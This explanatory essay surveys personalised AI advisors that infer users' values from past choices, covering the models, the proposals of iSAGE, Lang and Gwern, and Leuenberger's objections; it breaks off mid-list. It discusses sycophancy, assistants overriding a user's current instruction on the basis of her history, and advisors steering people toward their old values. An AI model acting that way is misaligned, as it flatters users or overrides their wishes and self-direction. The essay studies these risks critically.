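# Personalised AI advisors that infer a person's values from past choices: arguments, evidence and the risk of conservatism

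## What a personalised advisor is and how it infers values

A personalised AI advisor builds a model of what one person values and uses it to advise them. It infers those values at least partly from the person's past choices. Philosophers have written about such systems since the mid-2010s, at first as aids to moral decisions. The same method can also apply to questions about careers, money, health or family.

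Suppose an accountant with two young children asks a personalised advisor whether to take a job that pays a fifth more but would keep her at the office until eight most evenings. The advisor would look for earlier decisions in which she traded pay against time, such as overtime she accepted or refused, a transfer she turned down, or a holiday she cut short. It would also draw on what she has written about her work and her children. It would then estimate how much pay and time each matter to her, use those estimates to compare the offer with her present job, and reply with a recommendation and the evidence for it. The evidence might include that she usually chose higher pay but chose time on the last four occasions.

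### Personalised, generic and Socratic advisors

A generic advisor would treat the same request differently, because it applies the same built-in values or moral theory to everyone. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) lists Calvinist Protestantism, Stoicism and Peter Singer's utilitarianism as examples of what designers might build in. A utilitarian advisor, which favours whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, would work out how much good the accountant's extra salary could do and for whom. It would apply the same test to a user who had never cared about overall wellbeing.

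A Socratic advisor asks the accountant what she wants the money for, whether her reasons are consistent and whether she has her facts right. It doesn't start from a theory or a model of the user, and it leaves the conclusion to her.

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an early, simple form of personalised advisor. Their software would monitor the conditions under which a person makes moral decisions, point out biases and recommend actions based on that person's own values. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes their scheme at length. The user gives each value on a list, such as not harming others, legality, environmental protection and family, a weight between 0 and 1. The software then scores how far each possible action upholds each value, from 1 (fully upholds it) to –1 (fully compromises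 it), and multiplies that score by the value's weight.

In their example, a user gives harmlessness a weight of 1, legality 0.5 and the environment 0. If the software simply adds up the weighted scores, an act that harms nobody but breaks the law gets 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (–1) = 0.5. A lawful act that does moderate harm, scored at –0.5, gets 1 × (–0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the software recommends breaking the law. Klincewicz adds that the system could adjust the weights to fit the user's conduct. If the user keeps putting legality before fairness, the system gives legality more weight. An advisor that does this infers values from choices, and so treats whatever the user does as evidence of what the user values.

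Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) extended the idea in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, modelling their advisor on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial and consistent. Their advisor would also be impartial and consistent, but its advice would always depend on the user's principles. For example, it might recommend a particular restaurant if the user wants to reduce animal suffering. Since few people have a moral theory they could type in, the software would ask users what they think is right in various situations, store the answers and work out a set of rules from them. It could also learn from the choices of other people with similar values.

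Lara and Deckers proposed the Socratic design in 2020 as an alternative to systems that decide for the user and those that advise according to values the user has entered. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe it as a dialogue partner with which the user deliberates, testing beliefs against facts, logic and ethics. Lang doubts that such a system could be fully open about values, since something has to determine which questions and objections it raises.

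The more recent proposals rely on large language models, which are conversational programs trained on large amounts of text. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) object that earlier advisors worked from a fixed set of values, even where the user could edit it. They suggest a language model that infers a person's changing values from their writings and behaviour. Lang's version has two parts. The first is a digital duplicate of the user's present self, a kind of digital twin (a model built to answer or choose as a particular person would). The second is a projection of the user's aspirational self, the person the user wants to become, as far as the user can describe it. The advice is meant to narrow the gap between the two.

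### What a choice can express

Lang needs two models because a record of choices does not separate what people do from what they think they should do. A preference is a ranking of options, which a person shows by choosing or states when asked. A value is something a person thinks gives them reasons for choosing and would stand by on reflection. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) makes a similar distinction for decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. It separates preferences between actions, such as picking one patient over another, from preferences between values, such as ranking equality above efficiency. Values inform choices, but researchers who collect only the choices do not observe the values.

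An aspiration is an attempt to acquire a value one does not yet fully hold. A lapse, which philosophers call *akrasia*, is an act against one's own better judgement by someone whose values have not changed. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of Flora, who concludes that she ought to be a vegetarian and then orders the roast beef because she cannot resist it.

Any of these can explain a single entry in the accountant's record. Suppose she accepted an extra shift on the day of her daughter's school play. She may have wanted the money more than the afternoon at the play. She may believe that providing for her children comes first, and be ready to defend the decision. She may be trying to become someone who takes her career seriously, though the long hours do not yet feel worth it to her. Or she may have thought she belonged at the play but been unable to say no to her manager. The entry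 would be "accepted overtime" in every case, but in the last one good advice would help her refuse next time.

A recorded choice may also reflect very little of what a person values. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) showed participants the same pairs of kidney patients more than once and found that some changed their answers. Whether an answer changed depended mostly on how hard the participant found the comparison. People usually want advice on hard decisions, so this inconsistency is likely to be worst where an advisor would be most useful.

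These distinctions matter for the risk of conservatism, which here means a tendency to keep a person's existing values in place, whatever their political content. An advisor that steers a lifelong socialist away from every doubt about socialism is conservative in this sense, as is one that does the same for a libertarian. Conservatism differs from spurious stability, in which a model treats a person's values as constant when they are changing or unsettled, and from value lock-in, in which the values of a person or society have become hard to change.

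The opposite fault is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user has just expressed. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) contrasts sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user expresses now, with lock-in, which gives too much weight to the assistant's picture of who the user has been. The paper defines lock-in narrowly, as the assistant overriding a current instruction without permission. Conservatism can be much milder, with no new instruction for the assistant to override. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalisation, concedes that a system might make a user's current values so comfortable that the user never considers alternatives.

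### Fitting weights to choices

The most explicit way to build a model of someone's values is to fit numbers to past choices. The usual starting point is the logit formula:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(–(U_A – U_B)))

A and B are two options, and P(A over B) is the probability that the person chooses A. U_A and U_B are their utilities, numbers that represent how strongly each option attracts this person. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula gives a probability of 50% when the utilities are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 88% when A's is higher by 2. The probability depends only on the gap between the utilities. It never reaches 100%, so the formula allows for the person sometimes choosing the less attractive option.

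The gap, U_A – U_B, also equals the log-odds of choosing A over B, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B.

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman et al., 2020) uses the Bradley–Terry model to score patients from survey participants' choices between two patients at a time. Each patient profile i has a positive score p_i, and the probability that participants prefer i to j is p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each score as exp(U) turns this into the logit formula. Freedman and colleagues also tried a version that calculates the score from a weight for each patient attribute.

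Their model pooled everyone's answers into a single set of scores. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that an algorithm using such scores favours the same profile every time, even where the respondents disagreed. A personalised advisor applies the same mathematics to one person's choices.

To infer the accountant's values, the advisor describes each of her past options by its features, here pay and free time, and treats utility as a weighted sum of them. It tries out some weights, uses the formula to compute how probable each of her actual choices would be, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of her whole record. It then adjusts the weights until that probability is as high as possible. With the fitted weights, it predicts which option she would choose when considering the new job offer. A simple advisor recommends that option.

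An advisor might have a record of twelve decisions in which a woman was offered about the same amount of extra pay for about the same loss of time. She chose pay in the first eight and time in the last four. Because the trade was always the same, the model needs only one number, the gap between the utility of pay and the utility of time. If p is the probability that she chooses pay, the probability of her record is p⁸ × (1 – p)⁴, which is highest when p is 8/12. The advisor therefore estimates a 67% probability that she will choose pay, with log-odds of ln(8/4) = 0.69, and recommends the better-paid job.

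Equal weighting treats a decision from years ago as just as informative as last month's. Suppose instead that each choice counts half as much as the one after it. The latest choice has a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2, then 1/4 and 1/8, so the four choices of time add up to 1.875. The eight earlier choices of pay have weights from 1/16 down to 1/2048 and add up to about 0.125. Pay's share of the total is about 6%, the log-odds are –2.71, and the advisor recommends turning the job down.

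| Weight of each choice relative to the next later one | Probability of pay | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weighting) | 67% | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 37% | –0.55 |
| 0.5 | 6% | –2.71 |

The recommendation flips when the relative weight falls below about 0.89. At that value, a choice loses half its weight after roughly six further choices. The advice therefore depends on the length of the advisor's memory, but the advisor cannot determine the right setting from the twelve choices. A short memory is the better guide if the accountant's priorities shifted when her second child was born, while a long one is better if she refused four times during a spell of exhaustion that has since passed.

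A short memory also makes the estimate depend heavily on the latest choice. When weights halve at each step, the most recent of the twelve choices carries about half the total weight. If the accountant had picked pay in just that decision, the estimate would have jumped from 6% to 56%, compared with a rise from 67% to 75% under equal weighting. An advisor that forgets quickly therefore responds to lapses and careless answers as fast as it responds to real changes.

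A model that forgets old choices quickly still learns only from past ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that a system which learns only from historical preferences gives no weight to the user's future selves. The paper treats faster updating as a partial remedy for lock-in. To represent the user's aspirational self, an advisor also needs information missing from the record of choices, such as her own account of who she wants to become.

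### Similar users, fine-tuning and stored profiles

Few people have a neat record of comparable choices, so the advisor can also use other evidence. O'Neill and colleagues list surveys, questions that fill gaps in the model, observed behaviour, correlations with other people's behaviour, and the user's feedback on earlier recommendations. Lang favours combining testimony with behavioural data, because people can deceive themselves about their values, while behavioural data are incomplete and can be interpreted in several ways.

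One method borrows from recommender systems, software that ranks items for a user by predicting a response such as a click, a play or a rating. The advisor finds people whose past decisions most resemble the accountant's and looks at what they did when they faced an offer like this one, giving more weight to the closest matches. This helps where she has made no comparable choice, but it assumes that people who agreed with her before would agree with her again. The result also depends on how much of her record the advisor uses. If it matches on all twelve decisions, it finds people who mostly chose pay, whereas using only the last four leads it to people who chose time. O'Neill and colleagues thought a recommender that took account of users' moral concerns was the most feasible advisor in the near term, though they were writing in 2022, before conversational language models came into wide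 use.

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on texts by or about one person. The model predicts the next piece of each text, and small corrections to its internal parameters make the person's wording more probable. Over enough text, these corrections shift the model towards that person's opinions and ways of reasoning. iSAGE, the hypothetical advisor of Giubilini and colleagues, would learn this way from a user's reflections, social media posts, questionnaire answers and records of behaviour.

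The method needs far more material than most people have written. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists scarce data, high computing costs and overfitting (treating accidents of the data as lasting patterns) among the drawbacks of personalising through training. The fine-tuned model is also hard to inspect, because the accountant's values are spread over a very large number of parameters. In a fitted logit model, she could dispute the number for pay or the number for time. If most of her old emails date from years when she put her job first, those years will shape the fine-tuned model most, unless the developer gives later texts more weight.

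The fourth method leaves the language model unchanged and keeps a separate written profile of the user. After a conversation, the system writes short notes, such as "turned down a transfer in March to stay near her mother". When the accountant asks about the job offer, a search program retrieves the notes that seem relevant and gives them to the model with her question. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that this shifts the model's answers from generic to tailored to the user, even though the model was not trained on her information. The profile is easy to read and correct, but the advice depends on the search finding the right notes. If it misses the note about the transfer, the model's answer will not take that choice into account.

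Makers of commercial assistants have quickly adopted persistent memory; *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples. Researchers are also studying what such a memory should keep. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, to teach a model to maintain a memory of traits that users reveal only indirectly. According to *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), recent systems merge and reorganise notes, strengthen some and let others decay. Decay has the same effect as the falling weights in the accountant's example, and its speed is likewise a design decision. The wording of the notes also matters. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of values that a language model drew from casual conversations, recommends describing values as trajectories that highlight change,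 so that present patterns count as starting points.

The instructions that accompany an advisor's notes affect how much the past counts, even when the notes are identical. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives two example sets of instructions. One tells the model to use a memory where it is clearly relevant and not to force unrelated ones into the answer. The other tells it to always look for connections with the user's background, and to leave a memory out only if it is completely unrelated and would mislead. Under the second set, a note that the accountant "usually takes the higher pay" would affect almost any answer about her work, even after she has begun to choose differently.

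## Arguments that such an advisor could advise well

Supporters of personalised advisors claim that people can learn something about their own values from a record of their past conduct. They also claim that advice based on a person's own values serves that person better than advice based on a ready-made creed. The first claim is central to iSAGE, the system Giubilini and colleagues proposed in 2024, and Lang argues for the second.

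### The iSAGE proposal

iSAGE stands for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics". Users would choose the fine-tuning material themselves, and could include transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas and recordings of their speech. They could also connect iSAGE to their email, financial records and fitness trackers to keep its information current. Because these data are sensitive, Giubilini and colleagues suggest running the model on the user's own computer.

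A typical answer would describe "the kind of person who made the choices that you have made so far", including which values they put first and which option they would probably choose. The accountant might read that someone with her record puts time with her children above extra pay, and would probably turn the job down. The answer would also include iSAGE's confidence level, the factors it relied on and the weight it gave each. She could then accept or reject the description. Giubilini and colleagues think that even rejecting it would help her, because she has to ask herself whether it fits. That may be true, but if acceptance and rejection both count as success, her reaction can't show whether iSAGE was right about her.

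The main example in the iSAGE proposal is Alex, who cares deeply about family and loyalty. She calls her parents every week and visits them every holiday, until a new job brings long hours and frequent business trips. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE could point out that the gaps between visits are growing and suggest video calls before her next trips. It could also tell her that over the past year she has given less weight to family and loyalty and more to career and success, and forecast how her character might keep changing. Alex could then decide whether to slow that change or speed it up.

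The suggestion about video calls assumes that Alex still puts family first but is failing to act on it, whereas the comment about her priorities assumes that they have changed. Both rest largely on the fact that she sees her parents less often. Giubilini and colleagues do not explain how iSAGE would tell a lapse from a change of values, which is part of what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem (whether an advisor should hold to a user's earlier values or follow the new ones). Alex's employer may also simply leave her less time, in which case she has neither lapsed nor changed her values.

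### The argument from self-knowledge

Put as an argument, the case for iSAGE runs as follows:

1. People learn what they value partly by inference, and their own past conduct is part of the evidence.
2. People remember their conduct inaccurately, often in ways that flatter them.
3. A record of that conduct corrects their memory.
4. What people have chosen shows what they value.
5. So an advisor that infers values from the record can tell people things about their values that they would miss if they relied on memory and introspection.

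Giubilini and colleagues support the first premise by drawing on the philosophers Quassim Cassam and Krista Lawlor, who both hold that people often have to work out what they want from evidence. In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes Katherine, a young mother who hears the words "have another" in her head as she watches her son sleep. Over the following weeks she notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying "I think I want another" to see whether it seems right. She may then notice that she always imagines a child exactly like her son, which suggests that she really wants to have his early years over again. If she does want a second child, the thought that she wants one will make sense of her daydreams and also change them, so that she starts wondering how to go about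 it.

Katherine infers what she wants, but from what Lawlor calls "internal promptings", such as feelings, memories and mental images. Lawlor thinks inference from behaviour seems irrelevant in normal cases, since people don't need to watch their hand reach for a glass to learn that they want a drink. Katherine might keep her son's old baby clothes instead of giving them to charity, but Lawlor sees this partly as a way of trying out the desire. An advisor that counted keeping the clothes as proof of the desire would miss that Katherine was partly testing whether she had it.

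Cassam discusses the same example in *What Do You Really Want?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, and describes Katherine's evidence as psychological rather than behavioural. The book chapter *Knowing Yourself* defends this theory of self-knowledge and extends it to values. Someone may treat people of every race impeccably and still feel solidarity only with their own, so they can't tell whether they are racist just by reviewing their conduct. Friedrich Engels drank heavily and lived in style, yet it would be very hard to argue that he wasn't a socialist. The chapter concludes that people discover their values mainly by interpreting their thoughts and feelings, with conduct as supplementary evidence.

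The first premise is therefore plausible, but it favours an advisor that reads diaries over one that reads bank statements. iSAGE could read both, if its user keeps a diary. Giubilini and colleagues accept that feelings and imaginings are evidence too. They add that close friends sometimes notice patterns in our behaviour that we miss, which is a better argument for using conduct as evidence. Katherine's friends, for example, may well notice that she has started asking every new mother about her baby, even though they can't observe her daydreams.

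The philosopher Richard Moran raises a different objection to inference. A woman who learns from someone else that she feels betrayed may believe it without being able to endorse the feeling, in which case the information might as well be about another person. Lawlor replies that knowing what one wants is different from knowing what to want. Katherine can discover that she wants a child and still decide that having one would be a mistake. This reply works for wants but helps less with values, which a person has to be able to endorse. If the accountant reads that she values status but sees no reason to care about it, she has not yet learned that she values it, though she may have learned that she wants it.

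Giubilini and colleagues support the second premise with psychological research on memory, which finds that people tend to recall their past, especially their choices, in a self-serving way and to overemphasise some pleasant or unpleasant parts of it. They don't say how large these effects are. Errors about conduct also needn't produce errors about values. Alex could overestimate how often she visited her parents last year and still be right that she cares about them more than about her career. The premise still suggests that a record would be most useful where the truth is less flattering than the memory.

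Whether a record corrects these errors depends on what goes into it. A calendar is more reliable than memory about the dates of Alex's visits, but it doesn't show whether she spent them answering work emails. Her messages to her parents may be as self-serving as her memories, especially where she was explaining why she couldn't come. Users of iSAGE also select the material themselves, so someone who remembers herself as more generous than she was may pick the texts that make her look generous. Data collected automatically from calendars and bank accounts would reduce this bias, but would reveal less about feelings and reasons.

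The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also its weakest. How much a choice reveals about someone's values depends on what else they could have done. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that Alex either puts her career first now or still puts her family first, and that iSAGE initially assigns these equal probability. She will miss 80% of planned visits if she puts her career first, but only 20% if she puts her family first and can refuse business trips. Each missed visit is then four times as likely if her career comes first, so after two missed visits the odds that it does are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

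Now suppose Alex can't refuse the trips and would miss 70% of visits even if she put her family first. Each missed visit then favours the career explanation by only 8 to 7. Two missed visits raise its probability to 57%, and six raise it to only 69%. The calendar would look the same whether or not Alex could refuse the trips, so iSAGE also needs information about how much choice she had.

Some philosophers doubt that conduct reveals much about the person. *Knowing Yourself* discusses Gilbert Harman, who argues that situations explain behaviour and that there is no reason to believe in character traits as people ordinarily conceive of them. One piece of evidence is Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which participants were told to give increasingly strong electric shocks to unseen "victims". All went to at least 300 volts, and 65% went to the maximum of 450. The chapter argues in reply that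 character still explains patterns across many different situations. Its example is Woody, who labels his files, folds his clothes carefully at bedtime and complains about his teenagers' bedrooms. Fear of his boss could explain the filing, but only fastidiousness explains all three.

An advisor should give more weight to varied choices than to repeated ones. Twelve similar decisions by an accountant about overtime at the same firm may reveal more about the firm than about her. A few decisions of different kinds, such as where she chose to live and how she spent an unexpected week off, would be better evidence of what she cares about.

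Giubilini and colleagues also link choices to values because they think choosing partly creates values. They quote Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just actions. If so, Alex's business trips may be turning her into someone who values her career more. But in the theories of self-creation they describe, people form themselves by endorsing some of their desires over others, and Alex may have regretted every trip. The fourth premise is safer in the weaker form that past choices are evidence of values, and better evidence if the person still defends them.

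Giubilini and colleagues also cite Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in which language models judged people's preferences from descriptions of those people. The models were right more than 80% of the time when they were most confident. This is encouraging for prediction, but a model can predict what someone will choose without identifying whether the choice expresses a value, a habit or a lapse. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had not tested these abilities as a source of self-knowledge or moral guidance.

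Even if iSAGE did add to self-knowledge, that knowledge would have to help people live or decide better. Giubilini and colleagues think it would help people be authentic, or true to themselves, which they believe requires knowing oneself. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Cassam doubts that authenticity requires self-knowledge, because a fastidious person who lives fastidiously is true to himself even if he doesn't know he is fastidious. Cassam thinks the value of self-knowledge depends on whether it improves people's lives. He accepts that people need some of it, but mentions evidence that mild self-ignorance can increase wellbeing. On his view, the case for iSAGE would depend on how its users fared.

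### Changing values and other difficulties in the proposal

Giubilini and colleagues reject static values, and so also criticise the advisors that Giubilini and Savulescu had proposed. They think a person's self is fairly stable in the short and medium term but changes over longer periods with circumstances and choices. They cite evidence that even "moral foundations", which psychologists often treat as the source of people's political views, change in response to those views.

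According to the proposal, iSAGE would track changes in users' values by analysing patterns in their history. If this worked, it would show users a trend and leave them to decide what to do about it. It would then be less conservative than an advisor with a fixed list of their values. But the proposal gives no method for telling a lasting change from a bad year, or for keeping old emails from dominating the model. Even accurate tracking would not answer critics who think that such an advisor takes over work people should do themselves.

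Giubilini and colleagues concede that iSAGE's picture of its users could make them doubt their ability to describe themselves, which might lead to "moral deskilling", a loss of skill in moral judgement. It could also discourage them. For example, a committed environmentalist who learns that she has fallen well short of her standards might give up on the cause altogether. This risk grows with the system's usefulness because, on the argument from memory, a record helps most when it is unflattering. They respond that designers must think carefully about how iSAGE delivers its findings, but softening bad news would also weaken the correction iSAGE is supposed to provide.

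People may also manage only what the system can measure. Alex could schedule more video calls and close the gap in her record without becoming any closer to her parents. Giubilini and colleagues add that users might treat moral development as a game, or blame themselves for problems that need political change.

They credit an anonymous reviewer with the worry that language models could override people's authority over themselves and produce self-fulfilling prophecies. If iSAGE tells Alex that she has become a career-minded person, she may stop resisting business trips. Her calendar will then appear to confirm the description, even if it was wrong when she read it. Checking the advisor's predictions against her later choices would not reveal the mistake.

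Giubilini and colleagues call their contribution "theoretical only". They leave open which data best capture moral values, how the system should express uncertainty, and how people would interpret its answers.

### Lang's three advantages over generic advisors

Lang argues that personalised advisors have three advantages over generic ones. The first is that users don't have to choose a creed before getting advice. Someone deciding between a utilitarian advisor and a Calvinist one has little reason to pick either unless she already leans towards its doctrine. A personalised advisor can begin with the mixture of values most people have, such as happiness, friendship, freedom and keeping promises. Even a convinced utilitarian is likely to disagree with standard utilitarianism on some point, and a personalised advisor can allow for that.

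This advantage comes from personalisation itself, though Lang accepts that it doesn't make the advisor completely neutral. The developer still has to decide what counts as a lapse, an aspiration or a real change of values. Lang rejects letting users settle these matters too, because an advisor that replaced its theory of how values change at the user's request would be giving up the theory it had used to approve the request.

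Starting from the user's values also means that the advice is only as good as those values. Lang considers a sincere eugenicist who favours coercive sterilisation. Developers could exclude values well outside accepted moral debate, though this would make the advisor somewhat less personalised. Lang prefers to rely on the advisor's questioning, hoping that bad values survive scrutiny less well than good ones. This hope needs evidence, since the questioning might help a clever eugenicist develop better arguments.

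The second advantage is that the advice can fit the particular person. Lang quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's remark that ethical dilemmas are "problems for particular people". Someone deciding on a dying parent's care gets little help from general statements about autonomy and beneficence. Lang also draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, in which the options are on a par and the person has to commit to one. An advisor can't make that commitment for a user torn between law and botany, but it can help her see that the choice is a hard one in this sense, remind her why she once cared about each subject, and describe what each career would involve for her.

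The size of this advantage depends on how good the advisor's information is. A generic advisor can also take account of the parent's illness and the family's finances if the user describes them, but it can't weigh these facts by her values instead of its own. Lang compares personalisation to writing a detailed prompt, except that the advisor keeps the details and adds to them over time. That saves effort, but it also means an old mistake about the user can affect later advice without her noticing.

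The third advantage Lang sees in a personalised advisor is that it leaves the user room to grow, because it can revise its model of her when she changes. A generic advisor based on Bentham's utilitarianism would promote the doctrine as firmly after a thousand days as on the first, and would answer every doubt by defending it. Lang thinks this could hold back the user's moral growth and self-understanding.

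This advantage depends almost entirely on design. Lang assumes that developers would stop generic advisors from learning from their users, to keep the doctrine intact, but a developer could choose otherwise. A personalised advisor can also be rigid: if it gave all past choices equal weight and ignored the user's aspirations, it would keep defending her old values much as the Benthamite advisor defends Bentham's. Lang says that personalised advisors are committed to personal growth by definition, but that is true only of the kind he proposes, which has a revisable model of the user's aspirational self. He says the benefits depend on whether the advisor can reliably judge apparent changes in the user's values.

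### Guardian angels

In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the writer Gwern made a separate case for modelling a single user. A guardian angel would be a language model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences closely enough to act for them. It would draft their writing, direct other AI agents and screen their messages for scams and manipulation. Gwern's great-aunt has her daughter screen all her phone calls because she no longer trusts herself to recognise fraud. Gwern expects that more capable AI will soon put many other people in her position.

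Gwern is founding a company to build these systems, and by mid-2026 was exploring only a prototype based on Gwern's own large collection of writing. The proposal's goal is a hundredfold increase in productivity. It recommends designing systems that cost more than $1,000 a month, so the first customers would be people such as executives and researchers.

A guardian angel would rely less on passive records than iSAGE does. Gwern thinks such records soon stop being informative about a person's deeper traits, because daily life is predictable and people rarely do unusual things or examine their preferences. A guardian angel would therefore also question its user. It could run several versions of the model, treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, and ask about the cases where an answer would be most informative. It would then train on the answer so that it did not have to ask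 again.

Asking questions would fill some gaps in the argument from self-knowledge. An advisor could ask Alex whether she would have gone on the trips if her manager had let her refuse, or ask Katherine what she feels when she imagines a second child. Their answers might be mistaken, but they would give the advisor evidence about alternatives and feelings, which a calendar doesn't contain.

Gwern's aims overlap with those of Giubilini and colleagues. A guardian angel should enhance its user without replacing or manipulating them, and should help them develop their ideals, morals and personality instead of settling for "mediocrity and stasis". But iSAGE mainly gives its user something to think about, while a guardian angel does most of the work itself and eventually asks only a few hard questions a day. Giubilini and colleagues see Alex's disagreement with iSAGE as a chance for her to reflect,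 whereas her disagreement with a guardian angel means it has made an error that further training should remove.

Gwern would judge a guardian angel by how well it predicts its user, how often the user endorses its output and how much they have to edit its drafts. These measures favour an advisor that resembles the user as they are now. They would not show whether the user was becoming the person they hope to be, and Gwern largely leaves that development to the user. Screening messages could even hinder that development, because a filter that assessed incoming arguments by the user's present values might block manipulation but also good arguments for changing those values.

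Gwern claims that people could trust an accurate emulation as much as they trust themselves. But someone who keeps accepting overtime against her better judgement may need an advisor she can trust more than herself. Gwern wants the output to be what the user would have said, "but better", and leaves the user to judge what counts as better. Lang's advisor would also model the worker's aspirational self, so it could recommend refusing the overtime even if it predicted that she would accept.

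## The objection that it fixes values and takes over self-development

Lang thinks a personalised advisor leaves its user more room to grow than a generic one does, but critics think it leaves less. The ethicist Muriel Leuenberger raised this worry in *Should you let AI tell you who you are and what you should do?* (2024), a book chapter that Live Science excerpted as *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*. She then addressed moral advisors in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025), a commentary on the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025).

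The chapter covers any system that profiles people and makes recommendations to them, whether about music, careers or political candidates. Leuenberger accepts that such systems may come to describe people's values and character more accurately than those people could themselves, but she still has two objections, the first of which is about trust. If a friend suggests a date with his cousin, a person can judge whether he is sober, how well he knows them both, and whether he only wants the cousin out of his way for the evening. Leuenberger says people usually can't question an AI system like this, because companies keep the algorithms secret and even experts may be unable to interpret them. This applies less to a conversational advisor, which will give reasons when asked, although those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation.

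Her other objection would apply even to a trustworthy system. She thinks people create their identities as well as discovering them, and that relying on AI gets in the way. This objection combines four claims:

1. A model of someone's values attributes more constancy to them than they have.
2. Advice based on the model makes the person more constant.
3. Relying on the advice weakens the person's skill in choosing.
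4. Deciding who to be is the person's own task, even if the model predicts the decision correctly.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. An advisor with a perfect picture of the accountant could still leave her out of practice at deciding, and one with an outdated picture would have no effect on her if she ignored it. Evidence about users could confirm or refute the claims about constancy and skill. The claim about whose task it is to decide is moral, so measuring the advisor's accuracy could not refute it.

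### How constant the model makes values look

A model exaggerates the stability of a person's values if its errors mostly favour her old ones. A researcher could test for this by building the model from her record up to some date, then comparing the values it attributes to her a few years later with those she would by then endorse on reflection. Errors in all directions would mean that the model is inaccurate but not biased towards the past. The size of the problem depends on how much people's values change, which surveys have tried to measure.

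Values can also be unsettled. Suppose the accountant has never decided how much her career matters to her, and has chosen pay and time equally often. A model fitted to her choices would give a 50% probability of either, just as it would for someone who had thought the matter through and found the two equally attractive. If the advisor told the accountant that she valued pay and time equally, it would be answering a question she had left open.

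*Technology, Personal Information, and Identity* suggests another way an advisor could make someone's values look more constant than they are. According to the paper, people form their identities partly through a story that connects their past, characteristics and goals, and the same facts can fit more than one story. Technology that finds patterns in someone's data can therefore define those patterns as well as discover them. The accountant's last four refusals of extra pay could be the start of a life centred on her children or an interruption in her career. If the advisor's notes classify them as an interruption, her values will seem unchanged only because of that classification.

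Leuenberger starts from existentialism, particularly Jean-Paul Sartre's. Existentialists deny that people have a predetermined nature, or essence. Some facts about a person are fixed, such as where she was born and what she said to a friend yesterday, but within those limits she is free to become someone else, and she creates herself through what she does. If they are right, a profile presented as showing who she really is describes something that doesn't exist.

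A person may be free to abandon her values at any time and still keep them for forty years. A forecast that she will keep them would then be correct, so her freedom doesn't show that such profiles exaggerate constancy. Existentialism is more relevant to how she should regard the forecast, since it implies that she could still prove it wrong.

Supporters of personalised advisors have a partial answer to this objection. Giubilini and colleagues reject the idea that values are static and would have iSAGE track how its users change. Better design might therefore reduce the problem, which is most serious for an advisor that averages over a long record of past choices.

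### Bad choices and the self-fulfilling prophecy

Leuenberger says that constant reliance on recommendations might "calcify" people's identities. To confirm this, researchers would have to find that users' values change less than those of similar people who don't use an advisor. An accurate model could have this effect as easily as an inaccurate one.

Leuenberger argues that people develop by exposing themselves to influences and surroundings that don't perfectly match who they are. Moving to a city that makes someone unhappy, for example, may disrupt their routines and lead them to take up a new hobby. An advisor that is good at finding its users suitable jobs, cities and friends would remove some of those influences. The accountant might take an unsuitable job and dislike the work, but discover that she loves training the junior staff. A good advisor would have warned her against the job,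 and nothing in her record would have indicated that she would enjoy the training.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* makes a related point using the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of transformative experiences, which can substantially change what a person values. An AI assistant mostly can't know what such an experience would be like for its user, so one that holds users to their present values may keep them from having the experience. Before the accountant's first child was born, for instance, no record of her choices could have shown how much she would come to value time with her children. The paper also cites Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves, but a record of choices leaves out the values of future selves.

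Leuenberger's example shows that a poor fit can prompt development, but not that people who choose badly usually develop more than people who choose well. Someone may move to the wrong city and be lonely there for years. Her point supports leaving some room for unsuitable choices, but it doesn't show that good advice is bad for development.

Other people are also a source of poor fit, because they resist one another's wishes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that users may get used to assistants that don't resist them, or do so only as much as they find comfortable. Someone whose companions always agreed with her would have little reason to ask where she might be wrong. The paper compares one possible result, a spiral of self-reinforcing values and beliefs, to social media echo chambers.

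Leuenberger thinks that a self-fulfilling prophecy reinforces the calcifying effect. A system infers what someone is like, then recommends products and shows advertisements and news to match. The user becomes more likely to buy, think and act accordingly, and gradually turns into the person the system took them for. For the accountant, it could happen like this:

1. From her twelve decisions, the advisor infers that she puts pay first.
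2. It recommends better-paid jobs to her and rarely mentions part-time ones.
3. She accepts some of these recommendations without much thought.
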